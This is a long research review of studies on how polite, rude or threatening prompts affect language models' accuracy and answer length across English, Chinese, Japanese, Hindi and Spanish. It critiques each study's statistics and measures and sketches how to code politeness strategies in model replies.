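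Accuracy varied less in July, but too many things had changed to say why. The openings were new, neutral prompts now had an opening too, and the models wrote out their reasoning. Kumar and Dobariya also turned off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning. Writing out its reasoning probably explains much of the change for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose neutral score rose by 17 points.

That model also had the largest remaining gap between neutral and rude, at 3 points. Kumar and Dobariya report that it answered 25 questions correctly after the neutral opening and incorrectly after the rude one. The other figures in this table can be calculated from the two scores.

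| | Right after rude | Wrong after rude |
|---|---|---|
| Right after neutral | 478 | 25 |
| Wrong after neutral | 8 | 59 |

McNemar's test uses only the 25 and the 8. If tone made no difference, a split at least this uneven among 33 questions would occur about once in 200 times (p = 0.005). But these were the best and worst of seven tones, which form 21 pairs, and the largest of 21 gaps will often be large by chance. Multiplying the p-value by 21, a simple and strict correction, raises it to about 0.10. So there is some evidence that this rude opening did worse than this neutral one, but it isn't conclusive.

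Kumar and Dobariya examined the 25 questions that the model got right after the neutral opening but wrong after the rude one. They found that in about 20 of them, the model had taken a shortcut to a plausible wrong answer after the rude opening. One question was about the shape of a thionyl chloride molecule. The model miscounted sulphur's electrons in the same way after both openings, but after the neutral one it went back, checked and corrected the mistake. Kumar and Dobariya don't give a similar account of the eight questions that the model got right only after the rude opening. The model's answers were 35% longer on average after the rude opening than after the neutral one, which doesn't suggest that rudeness made this model hurry.

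Another of the 25 was missing the numbered statements that its options referred to. It consisted only of the words "Cultural homogenization" and options such as "1,3,4". After the neutral opening, the model made up some plausible statements and chose the right letter. After the rude one, it said that the answer couldn't be determined, which counted as wrong even though many users would prefer that reply.

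### Short answers and orders to be brief

In the July study, tone affected the length of answers much more than their accuracy. The table lists the average answer length in tokens and anything in the opening that might have affected length directly.

| Opening | Wording that bears on length | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | None | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
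| Very polite | None | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | Read the question "carefully" | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | Give "the single letter" | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | Don't give "any extra text" | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | No "useless commentary" | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | Answer "instantly" | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

Kumar and Dobariya report that average answer length varied with tone by up to 44%, measured against the longest average. Measured against the shortest, that gap is 80%, which is how much longer Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers were to polite prompts than to neutral ones.

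They conclude that tone affects the cost of using a model, because companies charge by the token. But the neutral, rude and very rude openings all asked for a short reply, and in all four models each of them produced shorter answers than any of the three friendly openings. The neutral opening contains no insult, so the instruction "Provide the single letter" seems to explain its short answers, and could well explain the short answers to the rude openings too.

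Friendliness might also lengthen answers. The study can't rule this out, because every opening without a friendly phrase asked for brevity or speed.

A few very long answers may also have distorted the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 10,358 tokens on one physics question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ten averages for the very polite opening fall into three groups, near 770, 890 and 985 tokens. That pattern would appear if some runs contained one or two answers of around 60,000 tokens, since each would add over 100 tokens to an average across 570 questions. If Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did the same, about nine such answers could account for its whole 44% spread. Median lengths would show whether the typical answer had changed.

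### Rude users in longer conversations

David Elsweiler, Christine Elsweiler and Anna Ziegner studied whole conversations in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*. They began with 30 people who had followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant that a human was secretly operating. More than half wrote in a style the researchers called hyper-efficient, with messages such as "next". One user regularly thanked and praised the assistant. Nobody was rude, so the researchers created an impolite style from Culpeper's categories, with insults such as "You idiot".

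They then had language models play users of each style in 18,000 simulated conversations with three small open models. The table shows the average number of words the assistant wrote for each step of a recipe.

| User's style | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-efficient | 43 | 43 | 30 |
| Polite and engaged | 50 | 53 | 38 |
| Impolite | 66 | 63 | 44 |
| Hyper-polite | 70 | 68 | 53 |
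| Engagement-seeking | 77 | 70 | 58 |

All three models gave longer replies to impolite users than to polite and engaged users, although one summary sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this result. The longer replies contained about the same number of separate facts, so impolite users got 21% to 33% fewer facts per unit of electricity. The paper's abstract gives the loss as up to 48%, but that figure is how many more facts per unit the polite users got than the impolite users.

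The simulated users differed in what they said as well as in tone. Engagement-seeking users asked many questions, such as whether to remove the zest, while hyper-efficient users often moved on. Impolite users complained with remarks such as "This is irrelevant!", which may call for an apology or another attempt. The study gives a good idea of what happens when different kinds of people use a cooking assistant, but it can't show that an insult by itself lengthens a reply. It also counted facts but didn't check whether they helped anyone cook.

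*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* also found that polite prompts got shorter answers, whether the politeness was explicit, as in "please" and "thank you", or implicit. But in Kumar and Dobariya's July study, polite openings produced longer answers than rude ones. One likely reason is that their rude openings forbade extra text, while a complaint about a recipe does not.

### A question-level test

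*Does Tone Change the Answer?*, published by Hanyu Cai and four colleagues in December 2025, avoided the main statistical problem. The researchers used 1,446 questions on anatomy, astronomy, college biology, US history, philosophy and professional law. They put each question to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout ten times in each of three tones. The neutral version had no opening phrase, and the other two began with "Would you be so kind" and "You poor creature", both from Dobariya and Kumar's first study. The researchers averaged the ten results for each question in each tone, then compared the tones across questions.

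With three pairs of tones, six subjects and three models, there were 54 comparisons. Four were significant:

- GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points higher on philosophy with neutral prompts than with very rude ones.
- It also scored 2.1 points higher on philosophy with neutral prompts than with very polite ones.
- Llama 4 Scout scored 3.2 points higher on philosophy with neutral prompts than with very rude ones.
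- It scored 1.9 points higher on law with neutral prompts than with very rude ones.

Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 54 comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for this. Some of the published intervals also aren't centred on the differences they describe, which suggests errors in the table. The intervals for the four significant results look consistent, though.

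The pooled results deserve more attention than Cai and colleagues give them. Three of the 18 comparisons were significant after they combined the subjects into sciences and humanities, although they conclude that tone hardly matters at that level. The share was larger than before pooling because a bigger set of questions can reveal a smaller effect. In the clearest case, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower on the humanities questions after the rude opening, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.1. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, which stays below 0.05 even after multiplying by 18 to correct for the number of comparisons.

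This is fairly good evidence that one insulting phrase slightly reduced one model's accuracy. It can't show that insults in general do so, because the study used only one phrase for each tone.

### "Please" and "I order you"

Most of these experiments compare courtesy with insults, but *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compares a polite request, "Please answer the following question", with a command, "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered each of 198 very difficult science questions 100 times with each prompt.

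The researchers used three standards for passing a question, which required a model to answer correctly in at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 of its attempts. Testing two models gave six comparisons between "Please" and "I order you", only one of which was significant. At the 51% standard, GPT-4o mini's pass rate was 6.6 percentage points higher after "Please", a difference of about 13 questions. GPT-4o's was 4 points lower.

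The effects on individual questions were much larger. Changing the opening moved GPT-4o's success rate by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. GPT-4o attempted each prompt 100 times, so luck can't explain gaps that large. Across the whole set, though, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

A user can benefit from such effects only if they know in advance which wording suits which question. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* suggests this may be possible. Adding the same emotional opening to every question usually changed average accuracy only slightly, but a method that chose an emotion for each question improved it more reliably.

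Instructions about format affected scores more than courtesy did in the Wharton test. By the strictest standard, removing the line specifying how to present the answer lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1 points.

### Newer models

Zhang and Li (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models scored how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the scores with human judgements. The prompts had five levels of politeness, with three wordings at each level. Five models scored 3,498 pairs of queries and passages, and the three most expensive scored 40% of those pairs.

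The rudest and most deferential prompts changed most models' agreement with the human judges by 0.02 or less. The main exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose agreement rose by about 0.05 at both extremes. It had been scoring passages higher than the judges did, and both extremes lowered its scores. This brought its scores closer to theirs but didn't necessarily make it better at telling good passages from bad ones. If the judges had scored more generously, the same shift could have reduced agreement.

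Zhang and Li suggest that such shifts could explain why rude prompts did better in some earlier studies but not in others. This seems plausible for grading tasks, but a multiple-choice question has no scale on which a model can be strict or generous.

The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that their rude prompts also told models not to waste time on explanations. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 120% more reasoning tokens after rude prompts than after neutral ones, and agreed least with people. If rudeness led to the extra reasoning, that reasoning didn't improve agreement.

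Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested whether the effect of politeness was small enough to ignore, setting the limit at 2 points. This is more useful than testing for a significant effect, because a small study can easily find none just by having too few questions. The models were classifiers that choose from a list of options, such as which department should receive a customer's message. The effect stayed within the limit on the main model, Jev 1.13, and on four of seven others. One of the remaining three failed its pilot because it rejected most requests. By comparison, giving Jev similar examples with correct labels improved its accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

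Bodner also found a statistical problem that may affect tests with MMLU. Scores on questions about the same topic tend to rise or fall together, so these questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. In a check where the true average effect was zero, intervals calculated as if every item were independent wrongly showed an effect 38% to 46% of the time. Bodner therefore resampled whole categories, and a tester could do the same with MMLU's subjects.

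No published study appears to have tested tone on the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The multiple-choice results above come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-nano, Llama 4 Scout and three Gemini Flash models. Bodner included the most recent OpenAI system in these studies, a classifier built on gpt-6-luna. Tests on stronger models will need harder questions, because a model that gets almost everything right has little room to improve or get worse. GPT-5-nano already scored above 99% in every tone on Dobariya and Kumar's original 50 questions.

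## Testing whether the best tone differs between languages

The idea that each language has its own best level of politeness for prompts comes mainly from a 2024 experiment by Yin and colleagues in English, Chinese and Japanese. They suggested that models pick up the norms of the culture behind each language. Finding that one tone does best in English and another in Japanese isn't enough to support this explanation, because differences in the questions, the instructions, the scoring or the model's command of each language could produce the same pattern.

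### Eight levels in three languages

Two of the researchers, who know all three languages, wrote prompts at four levels of politeness. Native speakers added the levels in between, and other native speakers then ranked all eight. In English, level 8 begins "Could you please answer the question below?", level 4 is a plain instruction, and level 1 begins "Answer these question you scum bag!"

The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in every language. They also tested one specialized model per language: the chat version of Llama 2 for English, ChatGLM3 for Chinese and Swallow for Japanese. The models answered between 5,200 and 5,700 multiple-choice questions at each politeness level.

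| Level | English: GPT-3.5 | English: GPT-4 | English: Llama 2 | Chinese: GPT-3.5 | Chinese: GPT-4 | Chinese: ChatGLM3 | Japanese: GPT-3.5 | Japanese: GPT-4 | Japanese: Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (politest) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 20.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 | 38.2 |
| 7 | 58.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 23.2 | 29.8 | 21.2 | 49.7 | 72.3 | 39.0 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 52.2 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 50.1 | 72.7 | 39.3 |
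| 5 | 58.1 | 78.2 | 50.8 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 51.1 | 73.2 | 38.6 |
| 4 (plain) | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 23.3 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 50.5 | 73.6 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 22.7 | 30.4 | 19.6 | 50.8 | 72.7 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 22.5 | 30.3 | 19.4 | 52.0 | 73.1 | 38.6 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 | 19.6 | 29.9 | 20.7 | 44.8 | 71.2 | 33.3 |
| Best level | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

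Insulting prompts (level 1) did badly in all three languages. They had the lowest score in six of the nine columns, and GPT-3.5 scored 3 to 7 points lower on them than on level 2 prompts.

The evidence that the best politeness level depends on the language is much weaker. GPT-4 did best with the plain instruction in all three languages. GPT-3.5 did best at level 8 in English, level 5 in Chinese and level 2 in Japanese. That looks like a difference between languages, but in Chinese level 5 beat level 6 by only 0.03 points. The specialized models can't settle the question because each was tested in only one language, so any difference between Llama 2 and Swallow in their best level could come from the models rather than the languages.

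Some of GPT-4's scores don't rise or fall with politeness. Dobariya and Kumar point out that its English score was slightly higher at the rudest level than at the politest. Its lowest English score came at level 3, which contains no insult and begins "You are required to answer the question". That score was 5.2 points below the one for the plain instruction.

Yin and colleagues compared levels using each subject's average score, which avoids treating related questions as independent. But they made 252 comparisons, 28 pairs of levels in each of nine columns, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would make about 13 of these significant. They also used only one wording per level.

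### Instructions that changed along with the tone

The English prompts go from not requiring reasons to forbidding them. The Chinese and Japanese prompts do too, but the ban begins at a different level in each language.

| Level | English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7 and 6 | Reasons not needed | Reasons not needed | Reasons not needed |
| 5 | Number only, "without reasons" | Don't give reasons | Reasons not needed |
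| 4 | Don't give reasons | Don't give reasons | Reasons not needed |
| 3 | You can't give reasons | You must not give reasons | Reasons not needed |
| 2 | Never give reasons | Don't let me see reasons | Don't write reasons |
| 1 | A threat if reasons appear | A death threat if reasons appear | A threat if reasons appear |

In Chinese and Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest on the first prompt that forbade giving reasons. This may be a coincidence, especially since the lead in Chinese was tiny, and the pattern doesn't hold in English. But the task itself clearly differs slightly between the level 4 prompts in English and Japanese, so comparing them doesn't isolate politeness.

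The scoring made this worse because the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right option appeared anywhere in the text. A model can benefit from that rule by discussing several options, so the rule favours prompts that don't forbid the model from giving reasons.

The English prompts also contain mistakes, such as "Answer these question" and "Giving the number of the answer only". Level 2 begins "You answer the question down below", which sounds more like a literal translation than something an annoyed English speaker would say. The less polite English prompts are therefore less natural as well as ruder.

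The native speakers' rankings show the order of the prompts within each language, but not whether level 5 is equally polite in English and Japanese. The English rankings also look less reliable. On a scale where 1 is the rudest, the prompt with "scum bag" averaged 2.00, while its Chinese and Japanese counterparts averaged 1.07 and 1.18. We would expect an average of 2.00 if about one in seven English raters had numbered the list backwards.

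Each language also had its own test. The English test was MMLU, and the Chinese test was C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. For Japanese, the researchers built JMMLU, mainly by translating MMLU, but they removed subjects such as US history and added others, including Japanese history and idioms. The C-Eval scores look very low because the official scoring tool marked only part of the test set, which made a perfect score impossible. A one-point gap in Chinese therefore represents more than one point of accuracy.

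Yin and colleagues suggest that very polite prompts did poorly in Chinese because Chinese exam questions don't use polite language. That is plausible, but the explanation is about exams and would apply just as well to a blunt exam in a very polite society.

### Why Llama 2's score collapsed

Llama 2's chat version had the largest drop in the experiment, from 51.3% at level 2 to 28.4% at level 1. The researchers also gave the English test to Llama 2's base model, which has no post-training, after adapting the prompts so that it would produce usable answers.

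| Level | Chat version | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| 7 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| 6 | 52.2 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| 1 | 28.4 | 51.2 |

The base model lost only 2.9 points between levels 2 and 1, while the chat version lost 22.8. This is good evidence that post-training caused most of the drop, which fits one of the rival explanations of tone effects better than it fits the idea that models imitate offended people.

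The chat version's score may have dropped because it refused some questions, rather than because it became worse at answering them. In one example, it replied that it couldn't answer "questions that contain threatening language or use derogatory terms" and suggested a more respectful wording. Refusing about 45% of all the questions would explain the whole drop if its accuracy on the rest stayed the same. Scoring only the questions it tried to answer would show how much of the drop came from refusals.

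The base model still scored a little higher with politer prompts, though most of those differences weren't statistically significant. Swallow also scored 5.3 points lower at level 1 than at level 2, even though its developers hadn't trained it on human feedback. So feedback training can't be the only source of the effect.

Given abusive prompts in Japanese, models sometimes did seem to copy the tone, as an annoyed person might. The rudest Japanese prompt addresses the model as *omae*, a rough word for "you". In one reply, GPT-3.5 called the user *omae* too and remarked that writing out reasons is important for learning. In another test, Swallow called the user a bastard, then agreed with what the user had said. Llama 2's English reply, by contrast, reads like a safety policy.

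### Summaries and stereotypes

The same researchers also had models summarize news articles. Politeness hardly changed the quality scores, but it did change the lengths. GPT-4's English summaries averaged 68 words at level 8 and 59 at level 4. The polite level 8 prompt read "Please feel free to write for 2 or 3 sentences", while the plain level 4 prompt read "Only write for 2 or 3 sentences", so the models may have been following the instructions about length rather than responding to tone.

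The languages also differed in a test of stereotypes. GPT-4 judged pairs of sentences that were identical except for a word such as "old" or "young". The researchers counted a pair as biased if the model responded differently to the two sentences, such as by calling one positive and the other negative or by refusing to judge only one. From level 2 to level 1, the average share of biased pairs stayed at 16% in English but rose from 13% to 28% in Chinese.

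However, the two languages used different kinds of stereotype. Gender was the only kind tested in all three languages, and there the share rose from 14% to 17% in English, 19% to 23% in Chinese and 20% to 32% in Japanese. On gender alone, the difference between English and Chinese almost disappears, but the rise in Japanese is still much larger. Insults may have a stronger effect in Japanese, but the Japanese test used different sentences and a different insult, so the result is worth following up but doesn't show anything about Japanese norms.

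### Later tests of the claim

No published study appears to have repeated the Chinese and Japanese tests on newer models. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* and Dobariya and Kumar both discuss the original experiment but use only English questions. Their mixed results make a large general effect of tone less likely but can't show whether the effect varies by language.

*The Honorific Effect* (2024) varied the form of address within Japanese, using endings such as *-chan*, *-san* and *-sama*, and compared physics explanations from six models. For all six, the text of the explanations differed significantly between forms. For example, a keyword search of GPT-3.5's answers found conservation of energy 3 times when the prompt had no form of address and 18 times when it had a form of address without an honorific. The models evidently reacted to Japanese social forms, but a change in the text doesn't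 necessarily make an explanation better or worse, and a study of one language can't show that the reaction is specific to that language.

### Five tones in English, Hindi and Spanish

The most ambitious later study is *No Universal Courtesy*, by Hitesh Mehta and three colleagues. They wrote 100 prompts for each of five tones in each of English, Hindi and Spanish, and published them as a collection called PLUM. They sent each prompt to five models (Gemini-Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3) once with no previous conversation, once after a polite conversation and once after an impolite one. This produced 22,500 responses.

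Three of the tones were positive politeness, negative politeness and a bald command such as "Explain quantum entanglement." Positive impoliteness included taunts such as "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." Negative impoliteness was condescending, as in "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway."

The study has several strengths. People with native or near-native command of each language revised the prompts, and they checked that the Hindi and Spanish rudeness was plausible in its own culture instead of translating English insults. They agreed well on how to categorize the prompts, with a kappa of 0.83. The study also asks models for explanations, which is a more ordinary use than answering multiple-choice exams.

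Programs scored every response from 0 to 1 on eight measures, and the composite score is the average of the eight. The table shows the study's detailed composite scores, averaged over models and conversation histories.

| Tone | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive politeness | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.489 |
| Negative politeness | 0.606 | 0.545 | 0.518 |
| Bald command | 0.631 | 0.528 | 0.526 |
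| Taunt | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.558 |
| Condescension | 0.615 | 0.502 | 0.536 |

A different tone scored highest in each language, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as a sign that models have partly learned each culture's norms. In Spanish, the effect of tone was statistically significant (p = 0.0005) and accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Taunts scored 0.068 higher than positive politeness, and condescension scored 0.045 higher. The effect of tone wasn't significant in English or Hindi.

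The study analysed each language separately and found a significant effect of tone in Spanish but not in English. This doesn't show that the two languages differ, because the English test may have missed an effect. A rough test of whether the effect of tone varies by language, made by combining the study's published figures, gives F(8, 180) = 2.0 and p of about 0.05. This is some evidence of a difference in the composite scores, but much weaker than the Spanish result alone suggests.

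### The six hypotheses

Mehta and colleagues also stated six predictions formally and judged each one. To their credit, they reported that the data refuted the first, which said that politer prompts would get better answers in a fixed order. Several of their other verdicts don't match the study's own tables.

| Prediction | Verdict in the study | What its tables show |
|---|---|---|
| Quality falls steadily from positive politeness to condescension | Refuted | Positive politeness, which should have done best, had the lowest average |
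| A polite history does best, then no history, then an impolite one | Supported | A polite history did best in 8 of 15 combinations of model and language |
| The best tone differs between languages | Supported | The averages differ, but no test compares the languages directly |
| Llama reacts more to tone than GPT | Supported | True across the three languages together, but in English both have a range of 0.069 |
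| With no history, a bald command does at least as well as positive politeness | Partially supported | True in 13 of 15 combinations |
| An impolite history makes later changes of tone matter less | Supported | The test for this wasn't significant in any language |

The full order for conversation history appears in only three of the 15 combinations, all in English. The study reports that no history beat an impolite one in most cases, but its main table shows this in only five of the 15. The evidence is stronger in English, where a polite history did best for all five models and beat an impolite one by a significant 0.030.

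The fifth prediction has the best record of the last five, but it got only partial credit. One reason the study gives is that Claude did better in English with positive politeness than with a command, but the detailed scores show the opposite (0.620 for positive politeness and 0.666 for the command). A bald command also usually did better than positive politeness in all three languages, which fits poorly with the idea that each language prefers its own tone.

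The study reports that negative politeness always did better than the other tones in Hindi. In its main table, only Claude and Llama did best with negative politeness. Gemini did best with a bald command, GPT with positive politeness and DeepSeek with condescension. Without Llama, negative politeness would lead the bald command by only 0.526 to 0.523.

The models also differed a great deal in Hindi, and the study's analysis treated those differences as noise, which could have hidden a real effect of tone. But the effect isn't significant even after removing the average differences between models (p of about 0.2), so the results don't show that Hindi prompts should be deferential.

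Some figures also contain errors. The composite should be the average of the eight measures, but for Gemini's answers to positively polite English prompts with no history, the average is 0.556 and the table gives 0.606. Three of the five models have errors of this kind in their English results, some as large as 0.055. One set of eight scores appears twice for Gemini, under different tones and histories, with two different composites. Correcting the averages doesn't change the order of the tones in English, but the largest errors are bigger than many of the effects, which are often around 0.03.

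The main Spanish table doesn't match the detailed one either. In the main table, all five models did best with taunts, but in the detailed scores DeepSeek did best with negative politeness. The significance test appears to use the detailed scores, so the overall Spanish result doesn't depend on this mistake.

### What the composite score measures

A composite score can rise because answers improve in ways that matter to users, or because a single measure gives odd results. The table compares Spanish answers to prompts that use positive politeness and to prompts that use taunts.

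| Measure | What the program calculates | Positive politeness | Taunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Similarity of neighbouring sentences | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Clarity | Share of sentences judged grammatical | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Depth | Spread of word meanings within clusters | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Responsiveness | Fit between request and answer | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Context retention | Similarity to the earlier conversation | 0.54 | 0.56 |
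| Non-toxicity | Absence of offensive language | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Conciseness | Distinct ideas per token | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Readability | Length of words and sentences | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Composite | Average of the eight | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Without the depth measure, the taunt's lead shrinks by nearly 90%, from 0.068 to about 0.009. Polite prompts score higher on responsiveness, which is the closest measure of whether the model did what the user wanted.

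Depth also largely determines which tone is best in the other languages, so the finding that each language has its own best tone is mostly about depth. It accounts for nearly all of the bald command's lead over positive politeness in English, and about two-thirds of negative politeness's lead over positive politeness in Hindi.

The depth score doesn't seem to work properly. Nine of the 25 Hindi averages with no history are exactly 0.000, though each covers 100 answers, and it's hard to believe that none of those answers had any variety. After a polite history, GPT's depth score for positively polite Hindi prompts jumped from 0.000 to 0.967. A calculation error seems more likely than such a large change in GPT's answers.

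Several measures also appear to be designed for English. Readability uses the Flesch formula, whose constants fit English sentences and syllables. With no history, Hindi answers average 0.76 and English ones 0.52, a gap that may come from the formula rather than from much simpler writing in Hindi. Non-toxicity averages 0.94 in English but only 0.50 in Hindi, probably because the toxicity program can't process Hindi reliably. The answers explain topics such as photosynthesis and cybersecurity, which give models little reason to use offensive language.

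The grammar checker and the program that scores responsiveness also seem to have been trained on English. Their errors on Hindi could change the ranking of tones if the errors vary with tone. For example, polite prompts may lead to more honorific verb forms in the answer, and a program that scores those forms wrongly could favour one tone over another. An error that was the same for every tone would lower all the Hindi scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Errors in scoring Hindi could also affect the study's conclusion that models perform 3 to 4% better in English.

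The study's labels also don't separate warmth from deference as cleanly as Brown and Levinson did. "If it's not too much trouble" is listed under both positive and negative politeness, although it is a textbook example of negative politeness. "Would you mind" and "If you don't mind" are also listed under positive politeness. The high agreement between annotators shows that they applied the study's categories consistently, but it doesn't show that those categories match Brown and Levinson's.

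### Why directness doesn't explain the Spanish result

In Spanish, the plain command "Explain quantum entanglement" came third, behind the taunts and the condescending prompts. Mehta and colleagues attribute the Spanish scores to the acceptability of direct, expressive speech, but if directness were the reason, the plain command should have done best. The taunt ends with the same kind of command and differs from it by insulting the hearer's knowledge.

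The taunt's lead over the bald command wasn't significant (p = 0.198), and neither was the command's lead over positive politeness (p = 0.098). These results are compatible with a slight advantage for directness in Spanish, but they don't establish one. Even if the taunts' advantage were real, the human studies of Spanish requests wouldn't explain it, because they measured how directly people ask, not whether insults help.

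"Spanish" is also too broad a label for the norm, because people make requests differently in Madrid, Quito and Montevideo. The annotators came from a single institution and, as stated in the paper, the prompts don't systematically represent regional varieties.

### Separating norms from everything else

A sound test would start with one set of questions that professionals have translated into each language, leaving out any that depend on local knowledge. Many JMMLU questions were translated from English, so researchers could already repeat the English and Japanese comparison using only the shared questions.

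The prompts can follow the procedure already described for a single language, using the same list of contents in every language. Native speakers from a named region should then give each prompt separate ratings for directness, politeness and insult, and say how acceptable it would be in the situation.

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026), which studies how the framing of requests affects AI agents' safety, offers a useful model for this check. Three native Korean speakers rated 60 prompts for naturalness, preserved intent, the intended social qualities and unwanted cues. The researchers then calculated how much higher each type of prompt scored on its intended quality than the other types did. For example, a deferential prompt should score well above the others on deference. The annotators rated the prompts jointly, which hides any disagreement, so separate ratings would be better.

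The same study also included neutral openings, including one to the effect that an ordinary work request follows. A cross-language test needs a neutral opening like this in every language.

Scores should mean the same thing in every language. Multiple-choice scores do if researchers match the final letter to an answer key and count refusals separately. For explanations, bilingual judges who haven't seen the prompt could check each response against a list of required facts. Before using any automatic measure, researchers should check that it agrees with native readers equally well in each language.

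Researchers also need to control for differences in the model's skill in each language. Suppose that an insult makes a model miss one in ten of the questions it would otherwise answer correctly in both languages. If the model normally scores 95% in English and 60% in Hindi, it will lose 9.5 points in English and 6 in Hindi, even though the insult has the same proportional effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing questions that the model answers about equally well in both languages with a neutral prompt. They can also put a Hindi opening before an English question and an English opening before a Hindi one. Mixed prompts are unusual, so they should supplement the main test.

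| Possible cause of a language difference | Change to the test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Use the same translated questions | The difference shrinks or disappears |
| Different instructions | Keep the rules on reasons and length identical | The difference shrinks or disappears |
| Measures that favour English | Use answer keys or bilingual judges | The difference shrinks or disappears |
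| The model's skill | Match its scores on neutral prompts | The difference shrinks or disappears |
| Local norms | Compare communities that share a language but have different norms | The effect of tone follows each community's ratings |

The last comparison, between Uruguayan and European Spanish, is the most informative because the prompts could use the same questions and the model's skill should be similar in both. If native raters in one country found bald commands more acceptable, the theory borrowed from human politeness would predict that such prompts do less harm in that variety. The prompts would need enough local vocabulary or grammar for the model to recognize the variety, and the neutral versions should contain those features too.

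Two languages differ in many ways besides politeness, including how much text in each the model was trained on. To link the effect of tone to politeness norms in general, researchers would need to test perhaps a dozen languages or varieties and predict the effect in each from native speakers' ratings beforehand. They could then check whether the ratings predict the size of the effect better than the model's skill in each language or the amount of training text does.

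The main analysis should test the difference between the effects directly. If rudeness lowers accuracy by 3 points in English and 1 point in Japanese, the result of interest is the 2-point difference. Because both estimates have error, this test needs about twice as many questions in each language as measuring the effect in one language alone. If 6% of answers change between right and wrong, as assumed earlier, a margin of error of 1 point would require about 4,400 questions in each language instead of 2,200.

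## Judging the politeness that models produce

Brown and Levinson's theory is about how speakers choose their words, so it should apply better to a model's replies than to its test scores. When a user asks a model what it thinks of their poem, the model may have criticism to give and several ways to phrase it. Researchers can ask people to respond to the same request and compare their replies with the model's. The comparison works even if the model has no face of its own, because the criticism threatens the user's face.

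### Coding a reply

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) gave people and models the same short scenes, in which somebody asks an expert for an opinion on a poem, a cake or a presentation. Each scene includes the expert's true opinion, on a scale of 0 to 3 hearts, and usually the expert's goal, which is to be informative, kind or both.

Zhao and Hawkins drew up a list of strategies, mostly from Brown and Levinson, to code the replies. Two language models marked every phrase that affected politeness and labeled each with up to three strategies. The researchers then checked all the labels by hand. The table applies their definitions to two replies to Jenny. An expert who wants to be both kind and informative gave her poem 0 hearts.

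| Writer | Words | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "You are talented" | Positive politeness (approval) |
| Person | "Put in more effort" | Bald on record (command) |
| Person | "it will be superb" | Positive politeness (optimism) |
| Model | "I loved the effort" | Positive politeness (approval) |
| Model | "I think" | Negative politeness (hedge) |
| Model | "a lot of potential" | Positive politeness (optimism) |
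| Model | "could use some improvement" | Negative politeness (tentative verb) |

The person's reply and the model's both start warmly, but the person's then becomes blunt and the model's cautious. The model's reply is also more useful, because Jenny learns from it that the problem is the rhythm and flow.

Coders need to know the speaker's real opinion to classify a remark. "The cookies tasted great" counts as an overstatement, and so as off record, if the speaker gave the cookies one heart, but as plain praise if the speaker gave them three. A researcher who codes ordinary chat logs doesn't know what opinion the model was supposed to have, so a test should state one in the prompt.

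Some of the labels are debatable. Zhao and Hawkins count "In my expert opinion, your painting is fabulous" as deference, although it raises the speaker rather than the hearer. They also mark every "could" as a tentative form, which they list under negative politeness, so a writer who makes many suggestions will tend to look deferential.

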